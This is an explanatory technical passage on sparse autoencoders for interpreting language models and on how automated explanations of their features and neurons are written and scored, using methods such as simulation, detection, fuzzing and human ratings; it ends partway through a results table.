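# Evaluating Sparse Autoencoder Features and Explaining What They Respond To

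## Sparse autoencoders, their features, and the two things that need evaluating

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts people can understand, called features. Some features respond to something recognisable, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences, while others respond to nothing anyone can name. One SAE may have thousands or millions of features, too many to examine by hand, so researchers have language models write a short explanation of each. Both the SAE and the explanations can be poor, and since 2023 researchers have worked on ways to check both.

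A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token passes through several layers, and at every layer the model represents it as a list of numbers called an activation vector. In Pythia-70M, a small research model, the vector that runs from layer to layer (the residual stream) has 512 entries. Each token is therefore a point in a 512-dimensional space at each layer, and the positions of these points encode what the model has computed so far about the tokens and their context.

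### Why single neurons are poor units

In some layers, each entry of the activation vector is the output of one neuron. Interpreting the vector one neuron at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a web browser sends to a server) and Korean text, so an observer who knows only that this neuron is active learns very little about the text.

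The usual explanation is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A 512-dimensional space can hold only 512 directions at right angles to each other, but it can hold far more that are nearly at right angles. A model can therefore store more properties of text than it has neurons if it gives each property its own direction instead of its own neuron. This causes interference, since a reading along one direction also picks up a little of the others. Interference stays low when the properties are sparse, meaning that each is present on few tokens, because properties with overlapping directions then seldom occur together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes the smallest case, in which two sparse properties are stored in one dimension. The best linear readout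 misses half of the variance of each. A readout that also replaces negative numbers with zero, an operation called ReLU, recovers both almost perfectly as they become rarer.

Superposition is probably not the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues also trained models in which superposition could not occur, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They illustrate this with a single on/off neuron and four contexts that never overlap, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires in one context only, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires in two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so training on next-token prediction favours the polysemantic neuron. This persuaded them to leave the language model unchanged and look for the directions after training.

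### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder, which turns the activation vector $x$ into a list of feature values $f$, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The list $f$ is much longer than $x$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder direction of one feature, the vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ in proportion to its value. The full set of features is the dictionary. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and the biases $b$ to lower this loss over a very large number of activation vectors (8 billion for Bricken and colleagues):

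$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the vector and its copy. The other term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the feature values times a constant $\lambda$, and it pushes most features to zero. Decoder directions have a fixed length of 1 because training could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the copy, by shrinking the values and lengthening the directions.

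Suppose, in a toy example, that activation vectors have two entries and the SAE has four features: French text in direction (1, 0), legal language in (0, 1), computer code in (−1, 0) and recipes in (0, −1). The encoder uses the same four directions as its weights, and all biases are zero. A token in a French contract has the activation vector (3, 0.8). The encoder computes 3, 0.8, −3 and −0.8, and ReLU sets the negative values to zero, leaving feature values of 3, 0.8, 0 and 0. The decoder returns 3 × (1, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 1) = (3, 0.8), which reproduces the original vector exactly with two active features. Four features fit into two dimensions only because French and code rarely occur on the same token. If a token has French at 3 and code at 1, its vector is (2, 0), and the SAE gives French a value of 2 and code a value of 0.

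Now let $\lambda$ be 2. The perfect copy of (3, 0.8) has a loss of 0 + 2 × 3.8 = 7.6. If training lowers every encoder bias to −1, the feature values become 2, 0, 0 and 0, and the copy becomes (2, 0). The squared error is 1 + 0.64 = 1.64, the penalty is 4, and the loss falls to 5.64. The legal language feature is now off, which is the sparsity the penalty is meant to produce. But the French feature has also fallen from 3 to 2, although it is on in both cases, a side effect called shrinkage.

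The encoder is deliberately simple. Stronger algorithms exist for finding sparse combinations of directions, but Bricken and colleagues worried that these might recover from the activations information that the language model itself can't access.

L0 is the average number of features that are on at one token. In the toy case, the count for the token went from 2 to 1. Training uses the L1 penalty rather than L0 because a plain count gives no gradient to follow. A dead feature is one that never turns on. In the dictionary of 4,096 features that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, 168 were off on all of 100 million examples. Dead features become a bigger problem as SAEs grow. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found that up to 90% of features died without countermeasures, and they got this down to 7% in an SAE with 16 million features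 trained on GPT-4.

Feature splitting happens when a larger dictionary has several narrow features where a smaller one had a single broad feature. In a dictionary of 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a dictionary of 4,096 they found three, which respond to letters in base64, digits in base64, and base64 that encodes ordinary text. In a dictionary of 16,384 they found many more. The three-way split reflects real differences in the data, but splitting can also be an artefact of the loss. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with two underlying features, where a randomly built dictionary of 1,000 features achieved a lower loss than the best dictionary of two. Whoever trains an SAE chooses how many features it has, so that number isn't a count of anything in the model.

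Much later work changed the way an SAE keeps its features sparse, often to get rid of shrinkage. Seven designs recur in the evaluations:

| Variant | Distinguishing idea |
|---|---|
| ReLU | The original design above, with an L1 penalty |
| Gated | One part of the encoder decides which features are on and another estimates their values; the penalty applies only to the decision |
| TopK | Keeps the *k* largest feature values at each token and sets the rest to zero, with no penalty |
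| BatchTopK | Keeps the largest values across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens get more features than others |
| JumpReLU | Learns a threshold for each feature, leaves values above it untouched and penalises L0 itself |
| P-annealing | Lowers the exponent in the penalty during training, which brings the penalty closer to a count of active features |
| Matryoshka | Trains nested subsets of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own, to keep narrow features from displacing general ones (absorption) |

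*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Gated design, which needed about half as many active features as the ReLU design for a comparable reconstruction. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU SAEs. Gao and colleagues brought TopK to language models, and *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) relaxed its fixed number of active features. P-annealing first appeared in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), a study of models trained on board games.

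### What good reconstruction leaves open

Squared error treats every deviation alike, whether or not it matters to the model. A more telling check is to put the reconstruction in the place of the real activation, let the model carry on from there, and see how much worse it predicts the next token. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for SAEs, define the resulting score, loss recovered, as

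$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the prediction loss of the untouched model, $H^*$ the loss with the reconstruction in place, and $H_0$ the loss when zeros replace the activation. With losses of 3.0, 3.3 and 10, the score is (3.3 − 10) / (3.0 − 10), or about 0.96.

The score of 0.96 is high largely because the baseline loss is 10. Zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Some researchers insert the average activation instead of zeros. If that gave a loss of 5, the same SAE would score 0.85, so loss-recovered figures with different baselines are not comparable. A high score against the zero baseline can also hide a large drop in performance. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE had a loss recovered of 98.2%, but GPT-4 with the reconstruction inserted predicted text only as well as a model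 trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

We can learn little about whether the features mean anything from even an accurate measure of reconstruction. Gao and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues both illustrate this with an extreme case, a dictionary so large that it has a separate feature for every activation vector the model can produce. Exactly one feature is active at each token, so L0 is 1, and the reconstruction is perfect. No dictionary could score better on these two standard measures, but this one is only a list of vectors, and it would not show that two French sentences have anything in common.

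Real dictionaries are far smaller than that, but good reconstruction doesn't guarantee meaningful features in them either. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues on artificial data built from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs with 3,200 features explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a close match in the dictionary. TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions in the same setting, so the result depends on the SAE's design. In a blind comparison of Gated and ReLU features, human ratings did not establish that the better reconstructions came with clearer features.

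Researchers therefore also test features directly, in three ways. The first uses a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a labelled concept from activations or features. Gao and colleagues collected 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying the language of a text. For each task, they trained a one-variable probe on every feature and recorded the best result. A successful probe shows that the concept can be read from the feature, but not that the model uses it.

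The other two tests intervene in the model. Ablation sets a feature to zero and records what changes. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) ablated a feature that responds to apostrophes, which mainly made the model less likely to predict an "s" next, as in "let's". Steering forces a feature to a chosen value while the model writes. Bricken and colleagues gave their model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held an Arabic-script feature at its highest observed value, and the model continued in Arabic script. Because SAE training doesn't use the model's output, sensible effects on that output are fairly good evidence that a feature is part of how the model works and not just a pattern in the data.

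### The dictionary and the explanation

All of these tests judge the dictionary or its features, and they can be run without describing what any feature means. Writing those descriptions is a separate task that must be repeated for each feature, so an SAE with 16,000 features needs 16,000 descriptions. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as finding a text that accurately describes the inputs that activate a given feature of a trained SAE.

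The Arabic-script feature shows how hard it can be to find the source of a mismatch between a feature and its explanation. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the model's training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises to 98% where the feature is strongly active and falls to 25% where it is barely active. The feature is also inactive on some instances of the Arabic article "al-", and another Arabic feature is active on exactly those instances. "Responds to Arabic script" is a good explanation by ordinary standards, but it still gets a fair number of tokens wrong. The explanation could be too loose, or the SAE could have divided the concept in an odd place.

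Automated scores have the same problem. Usually a language model, the scorer, predicts from the explanation where a feature will be on, and the predictions are compared with the feature's actual activations. Cunningham and colleagues published the scores of the first five features of one dictionary, on a scale where 1 would mean perfect correlation. The feature explained as "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and the one explained as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. A low score like these can have several causes. The problem may be the feature, since Han and colleagues note that many SAE features still respond to several distinct patterns, which a single short description is likely to miss. It may be the explanation, since different language models often explain the same feature differently, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that these models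 struggle with patterns that depend on the token before or after. It may also be the scorer. In the experiments of Bricken and colleagues, the scorer, Anthropic's model Claude, sometimes predicted the same value for every token, usually zero. The correlation is then undefined, and the feature received a score of zero however good its explanation was.

A correct explanation of a feature also doesn't show that the dictionary is good. Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a copy of their model with its weights randomly shuffled, which removed everything the model had learned. Many of the resulting features responded to one particular token, such as "span" or "file". Those features are trivial to explain correctly, but the explanations don't help us understand how a trained language model works.

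A list of the features that a language model really uses would settle most of these questions, but no such list exists. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason evaluation has to rely on many indirect measures. Artificial data and models trained on chess, where the position of every piece is known, do provide known answers, but results from either may not carry over to ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues searched at length for a single metric for whether an SAE was working and did not find a satisfactory one. At the time, they trusted no metric more than human judgement, and they used a combination of reconstruction error, the share of tokens on which features were active, toy models with known answers, and reading the features themselves.

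## Explaining a unit from its strongest examples and scoring by simulation, 2023

Cunningham and colleagues scored their features with a method that OpenAI researchers had built earlier in 2023 for single neurons. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method, using GPT-4 to write and score explanations for neurons in GPT-2 XL. This older model has 1.5 billion parameters and 307,200 neurons, with 6,400 in each of its 48 layers.

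### Explain, simulate, compare

The researchers first ran GPT-2 XL over a large sample of text and recorded each neuron's activation at every token. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, report that the sample was 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each. For each neuron, GPT-4 received the five excerpts with the highest activations, formatted as a list of tokens and their activations, and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.

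GPT-4 then acted as the scorer. It received the explanation and some new excerpts, without activations, and predicted the neuron's activation at each token. Researchers call this step simulation. Finally, Bills and colleagues compared the predictions $s_i$ with the true activations $a_i$ using the Pearson correlation:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})(a_i - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}}$$

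Here $\bar{s}$ and $\bar{a}$ are the averages over all tokens. The simulation score $\rho$ is 1 if predictions and activations have a perfect increasing linear relation, and 0 if they have no linear relation. The score depends only on the pattern of the predictions, so halving all of them doesn't change it.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the case of a neuron that is active only at "2000" but is explained as "the years 2000 and 2001". If its true activations on "from 2000 to 2001" are 0, 10, 0 and 0, and the predictions are 0, 8, 0 and 8, the averages are 2.5 and 4, and the correlation score is 40 / (√64 × √75) ≈ 0.58. On "from 2000 to now", the true activations would be the same but the predictions would be 0, 8, 0 and 0, so the same wrong explanation would score a perfect 1.

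Correlation also leaves open whether the errors matter to the model. Bills and colleagues had a stricter test for that, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, call the gold standard. It replaces the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measures how far GPT-2's next-token predictions shift:

$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{sim}}}{D_{\text{mean}}}$$

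$D_{\text{sim}}$ is the average shift when the predicted activations replace the real ones, and $D_{\text{mean}}$ is the shift when the neuron is held at its average. An explanation scores 1 if the replacement changes nothing, and 0 if it does no better than the neuron's average. Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation instead, because this test took a lot of compute and correlation seemed a reasonable substitute. They also checked that people preferred the explanations with higher scores, in case the wording carried information that GPT-4 could use but humans could not interpret.

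### What the scores looked like

OpenAI said in its announcement post, which shares the paper's title, that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly, though more than 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues counted about 1,700 neurons above that threshold, or 0.6% of the total. OpenAI described most of the well-explained neurons as not very interesting. Scores fell in deeper layers, averaging 0.147 in layer 10, and fell sharply when the model being explained was larger. OpenAI published all the explanations and scores, which made later checks possible, including a reanalysis in 2026.

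Lee and colleagues repeated the procedure with GPT-4 as the explainer and GPT-3.5 as the scorer. Randomly chosen neurons averaged 0.12, and neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's data averaged 0.23. The weaker scorer may account for much of that drop, but some of it is probably a selection effect, since neurons picked for a high score on a few excerpts tend to score lower on others. Human ratings were much more favourable. Five of the researchers rated explanations for the higher-scoring group from 1 to 5, without knowing which prompt had produced each one, and GPT-4's explanations from the original prompt averaged 4.37.

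The same study tested whether the long list of tokens and activations was making the explanations worse. The simplest alternative prompt showed the plain excerpts followed by the strongly activating tokens, which cut the prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the average score for random neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125, and the human rating for higher-scoring neurons rose from 3.5 to 4.3. With GPT-4 there was no significant difference, so GPT-4's low scores can't be due to the format.

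Explanations also tended to be too broad. The five strongest excerpts make this hard to notice, because they contain few cases where the explanation fits but the neuron stays off. To find such cases, Bills and colleagues asked GPT-4 to invent possible counterexamples, ran these through GPT-2 XL, and had GPT-4 revise the explanation using the activations. OpenAI reported that this raised scores, and later researchers built agents that run such tests repeatedly. More capable explainers helped too, although OpenAI found that even GPT-4's explanations were worse than humans'.

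### Top and random excerpts

The choice of excerpts for scoring has a large effect on the result. Random text shows how a neuron behaves in general, but most units are off on most tokens, so a small sample can miss their activations entirely. Cunningham and colleagues scored each feature on ten excerpts, 640 tokens in all. If a feature is on at one token in 10,000, a random sample of that size has only about a 6% chance of including an activation. A larger sample would solve the problem but cost more, because the scorer has to make a prediction for every token. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that earlier methods would cost about $200,000 for 1.5 million features of GPT-2. In 2024, researchers turned to cheaper yes-or-no tests called detection and fuzzing.

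The compromise in 2023 was top-and-random scoring, which uses five excerpts with very high activations and five random ones. According to Atkinson and Feucht, Bills and colleagues also chose it because a polysemantic neuron may have no short explanation, and top-and-random scoring at least shows how well the method would work if each unit had one meaning.

This mix inflates the scores of explanations in two ways. It mostly tests whether the scorer can tell very high activations from zero, so weak and middling activations, where a second meaning often shows up, have little effect on the score. It also seldom catches an explanation that is too broad. For the "2000" neuron, suppose one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001". The chance that at least one of five random excerpts does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the wrong explanation will usually get a perfect score. Huang and colleagues, who made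 this argument, left the five top excerpts out of the calculation. Those excerpts mention 2000, which makes them more likely than most to mention 2001 as well, so the real chance of catching the error is somewhat higher.

The score also depends on the proportions of the mix. If we add 96 tokens with zero activation and zero predicted activation to "from 2000 to 2001", the score rises from 0.58 to 0.70 with no change in the explanation. Scores from different mixes are therefore not comparable.

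### From neurons to SAE features

Bills and colleagues knew that single neurons might be the wrong units, so they also searched for directions that were easier to explain. They started with a random direction in layer 10, had GPT-4 write an explanation and predict activations from it, adjusted the direction to correlate better with the predictions, and repeated the cycle. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons. But the search optimized for high scores, so a high score is weak evidence that GPT-2 uses these directions. A high score for an SAE feature is better evidence, because SAE training doesn't involve explanations.

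Two groups applied the method to SAE features later in 2023, with some changes:

| Study | Units | Explainer and scorer | Text shown to the explainer | Text used for scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | Neurons of GPT-2 XL | GPT-4 for both | 5 strongest excerpts | 5 top and 5 random excerpts |
| Cunningham and colleagues | SAE features and other directions in Pythia-70M | GPT-4, then GPT-3.5 | 5 of the 20 strongest excerpts | 5 top and 5 random excerpts |
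| Bricken and colleagues | SAE features and neurons of a one-layer model | Claude 2 for both | 49 excerpts from the whole activation range | 60 excerpts of nine tokens from the whole range |

Cunningham and colleagues compared 150 SAE features per layer with the same number of directions from each of four sources: individual entries of the activation vector, random directions, principal component analysis (PCA), and independent component analysis (ICA). SAE features scored far higher in the early layers, but by layer 4 they scored at the same level as ICA, and in the final layer they had almost no advantage. Either SAEs work less well in later layers, or features there are better explained by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 wasn't shown. Every method scored much lower on random excerpts alone, but SAE features still scored higher than the rest, especially in the early layers.

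This protocol required the random excerpts to contain some variation in the feature's activation, which raises the scores. The requirement excludes text on which the feature is off throughout, and that text is the most likely to expose an explanation that is too broad.

Many polysemantic neurons appear to have a single meaning when judged only by their strongest examples, so Bricken and colleagues divided each unit's activation range, from zero to its maximum, into equal intervals and sampled from all of them. Co-author Adam Jermyn then rated 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons without being told which units were features. He formed a hypothesis about each unit and gave points for his confidence in it, how well it fitted the activating tokens, how well it fitted the tokens that the unit makes more likely, and how specific it was. The median score, out of 14, was 12 for feature intervals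 and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he could not form any hypothesis. Strong activations fitted the hypotheses better than weak ones did.

A gap this large is hard to attribute to chance or a lenient rubric. However, the ratings came from one person, who was involved in the project. The researchers had also removed 460 of the 4,096 features before rating, which were either dead or active on fewer than one token in a million and behaved oddly. Rating across the whole activation range did not become standard practice. Two years later, *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) still contrasted its approach with human studies that had used only the most strongly activating inputs.

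Features also did better than neurons under automated scoring. Claude 2 predicted 540 activations per unit, and its predictions correlated clearly better with the true activations for features. Bricken and colleagues used the Spearman correlation, which compares ranks instead of values, but the Pearson correlation gave almost the same result. In a separate test, Claude used the explanation to decide whether the unit makes a given token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

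Features from the copy of the model with shuffled weights had a higher median simulation score than those from the trained model, because many of them respond to a single token. Among the remaining features, those from the trained model scored higher, while those from the shuffled copy scored about as badly as neurons. In the test on output tokens, the shuffled copy scored at chance. A high simulation score could therefore show that a feature was predictable, but distinguishing the trained model from the shuffled copy required a test of the features' effects.

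Bricken and colleagues also tried to correct for their choice of excerpts by weighting each token by how common such activations are in ordinary text. Almost all the weight then fell on random excerpts, where features are nearly always off, and many features' scores dropped to near zero. A scorer could do well by predicting zero almost everywhere, and a few false alarms could ruin the score of an otherwise good explanation. Although the weighting is correct in principle, it measured little except how well the scorer avoided false alarms.

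### Checking the best explanations against the model

Huang and colleagues tested OpenAI's highest-scoring explanations. They drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 whose explanations scored at least 0.8, and took each explanation to mean that the neuron is on for all text that fits the explanation and for no other text. To find cases where the explanation fits but the neuron is off, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit and put each into a sentence. To find the opposite error, they searched a large corpus for text that turns the neuron on and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the explanation covered it. In a manual check, more than 95% of the sentences were valid.

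Neurons were active on 64% of the text that matched their explanations (precision), and the explanations covered 50% of the text on which the neurons were active (recall). The F1 score, which combines the two, averaged 0.56, compared with zero for explanations paired with random neurons. A neuron explained as "days of the week" was active in a sentence about Wednesday, inactive at "Thursday" in another, and active in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

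The F1 scores had a correlation of −0.1 with OpenAI's simulation scores, but all 300 neurons had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and correlations tend to be weak within such a narrow range. Huang and colleagues also applied a stricter standard than OpenAI. They counted any activation above zero, while OpenAI had said only that explanations with such scores account for most of a neuron's top-activating behaviour. The explanations may well be better at describing that behaviour, but anyone who used them to predict when a neuron is on would be wrong very often.

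Some of the problem is ambiguous wording. More than 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food or only pizza ingredients. Another neuron's explanation, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", may or may not include question marks. Two careful readers could test different predictions from either explanation. Huang and colleagues suggested that a formal notation, such as a programming language, might work better.

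Their other test was causal. If certain neurons encode the year in "The year after 2023 is", then giving them the values they have in "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. Huang and colleagues built tasks of this kind on numbers, verbs, time expressions and places, which together cover about 80,000 of the explanations. For each task, they ranked the neurons by the score of the relevant explanation, swapped the top-ranked neurons' values, and recorded how often the answer changed as expected.

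Neurons chosen this way had no more effect than neurons chosen at random, except on the task involving numbers. Huang and colleagues also found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer, though this may be due more to models spreading a concept over many neurons than to any fault in the explanations. But when they ignored the explanations and ranked the same neurons by how closely their activations tracked the relevant words, the effects were much larger. In the first layer, the top 20% on that ranking accounted for 80% of the causal effect. The activations therefore contained information about which neurons mattered, but the explanations and their scores had lost most of it.

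## Explaining millions of features and the choice of text to show, 2024

By 2024 the largest SAEs had millions of features, and scoring that many explanations by simulation took too much compute. That year EleutherAI released delphi, a pipeline that needed less compute. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared in October 2024, describes the pipeline. *Automating Interpretability with Agents*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, describes delphi as the current standard for labelling SAE features.

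### The pipeline

Delphi runs a language model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of text and records where each feature is on. Paulo and colleagues used RedPajama-v2, a public corpus for training language models, and cut it into blocks of 256 tokens. Most of their experiments used SAEs with 16,000 or 131,000 features per layer for Google's Gemma 2 9B model.

For each feature, delphi picks 40 activating examples of 32 tokens and puts them in a prompt for the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B. Each example is running text with double angle brackets around the active tokens, followed by a list of those tokens and their activations. The prompt also contains demonstrations. In one, the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and the sample explanation is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment".

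The researchers estimated that writing explanations this way costs $200 per million features. At that price, users can afford to throw away explanations that score badly. A 32-token excerpt can't show a pattern that depends on text much further back, and the researchers left such features for later work.

### Five cheaper scores

Paulo and colleagues treat an explanation as a yes-or-no classifier: a good one should let a scorer separate text on which the feature is on from text on which it is off. They argue that ignoring the strength of the activation loses little information, because a feature is off on nearly all tokens and most of the variation in its activation comes from whether it is on at all. Four of their five scores apply this idea, while the fifth, intervention scoring, deals with the model's output.

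In **detection**, the scorer reads the explanation and five excerpts in random order and answers yes or no for each excerpt as a whole. The score is the share of correct answers. Most experiments used 100 activating and 100 non-activating excerpts per feature, so guessing gives about 0.5.

In **fuzzing**, brackets mark some tokens in each excerpt, and the scorer decides whether every marked token fits the explanation. In EleutherAI's first version, the wrong cases were activating excerpts with brackets around randomly chosen tokens on which the feature was off.

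The scorer's prompts contain a demonstration for each test, both with the explanation "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". Three excerpts appear in both:

| Excerpt, shortened | Is the feature on? (detection) | Marked tokens (fuzzing) | Are the marks right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski | Yes | "tight end" | Yes |
| LSU defensive end Isaiah Washington speaks to the | No | "defensive", "to the" | No |
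| line, with tackle Byron Bell and guard Amini | Yes | "line", "tackle", "guard" | Yes |

The other two detection excerpts are about month names in *The Lord of the Rings* and advertising rules, and the correct answer for both is no. A scorer that applied the explanation to every football position would also mark the defensive end as a yes and score 4 out of 5. It would not make this mistake in fuzzing, because "to the" is plainly not a position.

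The two scores differed widely for one feature from layer 8 of Gemma. Its explanation, which describes verbs that connect a subject to further details, usually in formal or descriptive writing, scored 0.9 in fuzzing and 0.43 in detection. The feature activates on "is" in sentences such as "this is technically correct syntax". Fuzzing marks the word, so the scorer could identify it as a linking verb. In detection, the scorer had to classify sentences with no word marked, and the explanation helped little because linking verbs appear in so many sentences.

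**Surprisal** scoring rests on the idea that a good explanation makes activating text easier to predict. The scorer is a base model, which has learned only to continue text. For a text $x$ and an explanation $z$, the information value is

$$v(x) = \log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid \tilde{z})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the scorer gives to the text after reading an explanation, and $\tilde{z}$ is the stock phrase "Various unrelated sentences". Subtracting the stock value corrects for how predictable the text is anyway. The score is the AUROC of these values, which is the chance that a random activating text has a higher value than a random non-activating one. If two activating texts have values of 6 and 2, and two non-activating texts have 3 and −1, the activating text is higher in three of the four pairs, and the score is 0.75.

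**Embedding** scoring takes the least compute. A model with 400 million parameters turns the explanation and every excerpt into vectors, and the similarity between the explanation's vector and each excerpt's replaces $v(x)$ in the AUROC. An embedding model with 7 billion parameters gave similar scores.

**Intervention** scoring is meant for features that are easier to describe by what they make the model write. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes Gemma produce words about reputation, although the text that turns it on has no simple description. Its detection score was only 0.6. To score such a feature, delphi cuts each prompt off at the first token where the feature is on, raises the feature's activation from there on, and lets the model write up to eight tokens. The model also continues the same prompt undisturbed. A scorer then estimates how probable the explanation is given each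 text:

$$S = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{i}\,\log p(z \mid i) - \mathbb{E}_{g}\,\log p(z \mid g)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $i$ is a text written with the intervention, $g$ is a text written without it, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average. If the log probability of "reputation" is −5 after $g$ and −2 after $i$, the prompt contributes 3 to the score.

A strong enough intervention can make the model write the same word after every prompt, which is trivial to describe. Features would then score higher just because someone had pushed them harder. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features at equal strength, defined as the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token probabilities without the intervention, $p$, and with it, $p_I$:

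$$\sigma = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_t p(t \mid x)\,\log\frac{p(t \mid x)}{p_I(t \mid x)}\right]$$

The sum runs over all possible next tokens $t$. An intervention that changes nothing has a strength of 0, and one that changes the probabilities of two equally likely tokens to 90% and 10% has a strength of about 0.51. For each feature, a search adjusts the push until $\sigma$ is within about 10% of a chosen value.

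In layer 32 of Gemma, SAE features scored higher on this test than the features of a randomly initialised SAE, and the SAE features' own explanations scored higher than explanations shuffled between features. Intervention scores were slightly negatively correlated with fuzzing scores. Some features that look meaningless from their inputs therefore have effects that are easy to describe. Work in 2025 and 2026 used those effects to build explanations.

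Detection and fuzzing cost much less than simulation. With 100 excerpts per feature and Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, 100,000 features cost about $590 for detection, $680 for fuzzing and $3,600 for the cheapest form of simulation. That form needs token probabilities that the providers of leading closed models don't release. Predicting one token at a time instead would cost $219,100 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Embedding scoring costs about $50. Checking explanations by detection, at almost $5,900 per million features, still costs far more than writing them.

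### How far the scores agree

Paulo and colleagues scored 800 explanations and compared the scores by Spearman correlation. In a separate test, people rated 81 explanations against about 700 excerpts on a scale from 1 (unrelated to the text) to 4 (describes the activation of the tokens).

| | Detection | Simulation | Embedding | Surprisal | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
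| Detection | | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Simulation | | | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Embedding | | | | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | | | | | 0.34 |

Fuzzing and simulation both depend on finding the right tokens, while embedding and surprisal depend on recognising the right kind of text. Detection correlates well with both fuzzing and embedding. The correlation between simulation and surprisal is only 0.15, though both score the same explanations, so ranking features by one would give a very different list from ranking them by the other.

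Individual cases show why an explanation can score well in fuzzing or embedding but poorly in simulation. An explanation about web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 in fuzzing but 0.19 in simulation. In fuzzing, the scorer only had to tell marked web addresses from other marked text, but in simulation it had to predict which parts of an address activate the feature. Another explanation, about words that connect clauses or indicate movement, scored 0.74 in embedding and 0.04 in simulation. Most of the activating sentences mentioned movement, but the simulator picked the wrong words in them.

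The human ratings favour fuzzing, but the top of the rating scale refers to token activation, which is close to what fuzzing tests. Raters who see one excerpt at a time are also unlikely to notice when an explanation fits a lot of text on which the feature is off. The ratings are therefore better evidence that fuzzing measures how well an explanation fits activating text than that it catches explanations that are too broad.

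In EleutherAI's July 2024 experiments, fuzzing results mostly matched detection results on correctly marked excerpts, but the scorer did badly at spotting wrongly marked ones, even though the wrong tokens were random. EleutherAI suspected that the task was too hard for the scorer. A combined fuzzing and detection score still had a Pearson correlation of 0.61 with simulation scores.

### Strong and weak examples

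With cheap scores, the researchers could test which examples the explainer should see. They compared three ways of choosing the 40 examples, on more than 500 features from the dictionary of 131,000. These are the median scores:

| Examples shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the strongest only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random activating examples | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
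| Equal numbers from each activation level | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
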